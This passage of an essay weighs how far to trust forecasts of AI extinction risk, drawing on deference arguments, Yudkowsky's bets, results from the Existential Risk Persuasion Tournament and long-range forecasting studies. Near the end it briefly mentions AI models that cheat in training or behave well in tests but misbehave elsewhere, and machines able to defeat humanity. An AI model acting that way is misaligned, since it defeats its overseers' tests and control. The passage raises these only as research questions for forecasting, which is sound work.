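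The same applies to the people who moved towards Yudkowsky's view. Someone who goes from 0.1% to 10% has conceded that the danger is serious, but is still much closer to Garfinkel's estimate than to 95%.

#### When the exact number matters

Ngo thought we should defer to original thinkers mainly about which ideas to take seriously, and that their exact probabilities matter less. He suggested first correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence, then giving the corrected view substantial weight. His example was a project worth funding only if a few of Yudkowsky's central claims are true. If Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them and everyone else is 10% sure, Ngo would halve the 90% to 45% and give it 30% of the weight, for a total of 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%. The project then looks about twice as valuable as it would to someone who ignored Yudkowsky, but a factor of two seldom changes a decision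 about such an uncertain project.

Shah disagreed, because the probability of doom also affects how much other work is worth. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, then preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity's future in only one world out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it does so in half of them. Someone deciding whether to move money from pandemics to AI would value the work on pandemics 5,000 times as much on the second estimate as on the first.

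How much a forecaster's calibration matters depends on who is using the forecasts. Researchers looking for neglected problems can learn a lot from an original but badly calibrated thinker, because they will test the ideas themselves. Governments and charities have to compare one danger with another, so they need well-calibrated probabilities. Yudkowsky's record supports listening to him about which problems to study, but it gives much less support to adopting his probability of extinction.

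### Who looks for disagreements to bet on

Kokotajlo's test of people is whether they look for disagreements and offer to bet on them. The test works only by comparison, so someone deciding whether to defer to MIRI should name the other people she might defer to and ask whether MIRI makes specific predictions and seeks out bets more often than they do.

Kokotajlo rated MIRI above the average intellectual on this test, but thought that he and Barnett, who disagree with each other, both had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky once wrote that he considered naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and feared that his stated probabilities would be stupider than his intuitions. That may honestly describe how he thinks, but it leaves others with little to check.

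Yudkowsky has made at least one bet about the end state. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still alive on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030. Paying in advance solves the problem that a pessimist who won could never collect. But the terms amount to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which someone certain that humanity would survive might accept if she expected to earn more by investing the $100. The bet therefore shows that Yudkowsky is willing to lose money and admit a mistake in public, but it is weak evidence of how confident he is.

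People can apply Kokotajlo's test to a forecaster whose main prediction can't be checked for decades, but it measures candour more than accuracy. A forecaster may seek out bets and lose most of them, or may decline to bet because she expects the same near future as everyone else.

### A tournament that scored the experts

Judging one person by a few famous predictions leaves a lot of room for selection bias. The alternative is to ask many people the same questions, record all their answers and check them later. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Over four stages, they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive reasons.

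The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports forecasts by experts and superforecasters on questions ranging from the next couple of years to the end of the century. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, as in the smaller project with sceptics and concerned participants.

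By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They concerned AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
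|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On average, the superforecasters had given these four outcomes a probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. The outcomes are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models led to all of them. Their combined likelihood ratio in the experts' favour is therefore probably much nearer to 3 or 4 than to the 65 or so obtained by multiplying the four separate ratios. Yudkowsky had given the gold medal a probability of at least 16%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure.

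By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more than the superforecasters. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 600,000 from the experts and 320,000 from the superforecasters.

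Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance. This may be partly because opposite mistakes cancelled out, since people who expected rapid progress in every technology would have done comparatively well on AI and badly on hydrogen. The four results in the table are therefore more useful than the overall score for deciding whom to trust about AI, though four related results are limited evidence.

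The participants did know more than the public. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about where the bottom 3% of participants would be. But individual participants couldn't beat either of two very simple rules, always predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

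### What the missing correlation means

The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on the early questions to judge whose views about 2100 deserve the most trust. But they found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their level of worry about extinction.

This result does rule out a strong relationship between these scores and these estimates of risk. If all 169 participants are included, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation stronger than about 0.15 in either direction, so a strong relationship would have been visible. Neither those who expect AI to be safe nor those who expect it to be deadly can now claim that the people who were right about 2022 to 2025 agree with them. On this evidence, a good short-run record gives no particular support to a low estimate of risk, although some people had found the superforecasters' 1% reassuring because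 of their excellent records.

The result can't show that skill at near questions fails to carry over to distant ones. To measure that, we would have to score the forecasts for 2100, which we can't do until then. The organisers instead compared people's past accuracy with their beliefs. The correlation between the two would also be zero if skill did carry over but the evidence about AI was so thin that skilled forecasters honestly disagreed about it.

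A real relationship could also have gone unnoticed. When two quantities are measured with error, the correlation between the measurements is weaker than the true one:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the share of the differences between people that reflects something real, such as skill or settled beliefs, and not noise. If reliability were 30% for a skill score based on 38 questions and 50% for estimates of extinction, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and worry would be observed as 0.4 × √(0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.15. The organisers could easily have missed a correlation that small.

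Estimates of extinction risk are probably noisy. In a survey of the public, people gave answers about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when it used percentages. An Institute staff member thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants much less, since most of the experts had already considered the question and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

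The early questions were also poorly suited to separating the participants most concerned about AI from those least concerned. The two groups largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions while disagreeing about extinction. Two people who give the same answers get the same score, even if they disagree about 2100. Their scores therefore give no reason to favor either view of 2100, just as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 gives no reason to favor either of two theories.

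Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which do little to distinguish between forecasters. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 5%, and it doesn't happen, the odds that the first person's forecasts are the more accurate ones rise by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. After ten such events, odds that started even favour the first person by only about 1.5 to 1. Yet the difference between 1% and 5% matters to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster.

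A more serious problem is that predicting no change usually works in the short run. A person who always expects tomorrow to be like today will do well on most short-run questions, and will also say that humanity won't die out. The habit that gives her a good score also makes her extinction forecast worthless, because she would make the same forecast whether or not a catastrophe was coming. Pessimists can fairly complain that short-run scores reward this habit, though optimists can reply that people with this habit have been right about most predicted catastrophes.

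The organisers also tried a measure that doesn't require waiting for outcomes. They asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower probabilities of extinction from every source. They may have understood the arguments on both sides, but it may also be easier for people with ordinary opinions to guess what others think, so the result is weak evidence that the risk is low.

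The 6% also may not represent experts in general, because it comes from those who were willing to spend months on a tournament about the end of the world. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common.

The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%, so a yes would favor the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9. Like the Olympiad medal, it would be better evidence of who understands the pace of AI than of who understands its goals.

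### Accuracy over decades

From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence agency sponsored a forecasting tournament, which showed that keeping score can identify people who are much more accurate than average. These people became known as superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes extending such methods to questions about the distant future as an open problem. The same review reports an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. At first, both AI researchers and superforecasters expected far too little progress. By the second year, the AI researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters still expected too little. General forecasting skill apparently could not replace learning how this technology behaves.

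The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped to run the intelligence agency's tournament, had earlier spent two decades scoring forecasts by 284 political experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that experts who explained everything by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. The single-idea experts did worst on long-range questions in their own specialities. This should trouble anyone who forecasts extinction from a single theory, and equally any optimist who explains everything by the history of technology.

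Few studies have scored forecasts over much longer periods, because someone must have recorded the forecasts long ago. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked experts how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons, or various borders were to change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. He and his colleagues published the results in 2023. To give long-range forecasters a fair chance, they had picked things that change slowly.

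Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it better than specialists in other subjects did, but specialists in borders had no such advantage on their own subject. Accuracy also fell faster on borders as forecasts reached further ahead, even though expertise hadn't helped there in the short run either. This is some of the best evidence that near and distant accuracy are connected, and it suggests that the connection depends on the subject. A specialist who does better than outsiders over five years may well know something that is still useful over twenty-five, but success on one subject is little evidence of accuracy on another.

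Nuclear proliferation is also easier to forecast than extinction. Building a bomb takes years and requires particular materials and factories. It has also happened several times, so a specialist can apply lessons from Pakistan to Iran.

Climate scientists have done well over similar periods. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened afterwards. Ten matched the observed warming. When the researchers corrected for errors in the modellers' assumptions about greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, the number rose to 14. So the modellers understood how the climate responds to greenhouse gases better than they could predict how much people would emit.

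That distinction also applies to AI. A forecaster might be right about how machines respond to training and wrong about when anyone will build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's failed predictions about dates count mostly against his judgment of timing, and the experts' better forecasts of test scores are little evidence that they understand how machines respond to training.

#### What would make the skill carry over

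Skill is likely to carry over from a near question to a distant one when the same causes decide both. The same physics warms the Earth over ten years and over fifty, so a climate model that fails early is likely to fail later. Whether AI kills everyone depends on what goals training produces, whether those goals survive as a machine becomes more powerful, and whether people can correct their mistakes. Very few of the tournament's 38 questions touched on any of these. A forecaster who predicted the price of hydrogen and the scores on MMLU has shown that she can judge technological trends, so people should trust her more on such trends.

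A more relevant record would come from questions about how training affects each new generation of AI. Forecasters could say in advance whether a method that stops one model from cheating will still work on its more capable successor, or how often a model that behaves well in tests will misbehave in situations its makers didn't foresee. The questions should be ones that optimists and pessimists answer differently, and there should be enough of them to separate skill from luck. If one side gave a 60% chance to what happened and the other gave 40%, each independent question would multiply the odds in favor of the first side by 1.5, and eight would multiply them by about 26.

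Someone who did well on these questions for several generations of AI would deserve more trust about the next generation than someone who had predicted only test scores. People disagree about how much more trust she would deserve about superintelligence. If AI improves along a continuum, as Barnett and colleagues think, forecasting each generation is a slightly harder version of the same test. If there is a sharp divide between machines that can defeat humanity and those that can't, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, her whole record is about machines that can't, and different causes may decide the outcome once machines can.
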